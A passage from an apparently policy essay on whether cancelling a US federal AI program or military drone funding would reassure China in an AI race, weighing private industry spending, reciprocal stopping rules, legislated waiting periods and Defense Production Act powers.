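Talks with China could still make stopping rules more useful. NATO's offer to cancel its missiles worked partly because years of negotiations gave the Soviet Union time to learn what the terms meant. If Congress ever wrote a reciprocal trigger, American diplomats could explain what evidence of Chinese restraint would satisfy it, and Chinese diplomats could say what evidence they would want in return. But American diplomats could not guarantee that the program would stop on those terms, because neither the president nor Congress can stop it alone.

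### Whether cancellation would matter while companies keep building

American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. The Senate's proposed ceiling for Genesis would be less than a quarter of 1 percent of even $200 billion. If Congress cancelled the program, the companies would keep their chips, models and staff, and the government would lose some researchers' access to them. On this view, how easily Washington can stop its own program hardly matters, because cancelling it would neither encourage nor reassure China.

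The worked model supports this. Staying in the race for three years lowered the waiting rival's payoff by 30, and the end of the program raised it by 100. If companies carried on 80 percent of the program's work, that gain would fall to 20, and the rival would not wait even if it were certain that the program would end. Reassurance fails for the same reason. If the rival held back while the government stopped and the companies continued, it would in effect be holding back alone, which is its worst outcome in every version of the model.

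For Genesis, the objection is mostly right. Industry contributes to the program, so the government depends on the companies more than they depend on it. Chinese planners may also see little difference between the government and the companies. If they assume the American state can use OpenAI's and Google's models whenever it wants, a halt limited to federal laboratories would look like a token gesture, or even a deception. Companies have paused on their own, but only briefly and partially, and the accord gives the government no power to make them stop.

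To reassure China, then, a stopping rule would have to cover the private developers, and that requires a law. The waiting periods that Amodei has asked Congress to impose would do this for American companies. A rival would also find them much harder to dismiss than the end of a research program, because it could compare them with what the companies released and when. Trump could still veto such a law, and Congress could later repeal it.

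The objection is weaker for military AI. Private companies don't buy fleets of armed drones, so if Congress refuses the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, no private customer will make up the difference. A rival that cared mainly about American weapons would have good reason to follow that vote, and some reason to wait for it. The funding is also fragile by accident, because it depends on a party-line bill that the incoming majority opposes for reasons that have little to do with AI or China.

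It would also be weaker if the government took over the development of the most advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president may be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct industrial supplies for national defense, to reserve so much computing power for a federal project that nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether he could do this without Congress or the courts. If he did, cancelling the project would have serious consequences, because it would contain almost all of the country's most advanced AI work.

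Even then, the chips might sit idle under inspection after cancellation, or the government might return them to the companies, which would resume training within weeks. If a sunset clause specified only the end date, a rival would have to guess which would happen.
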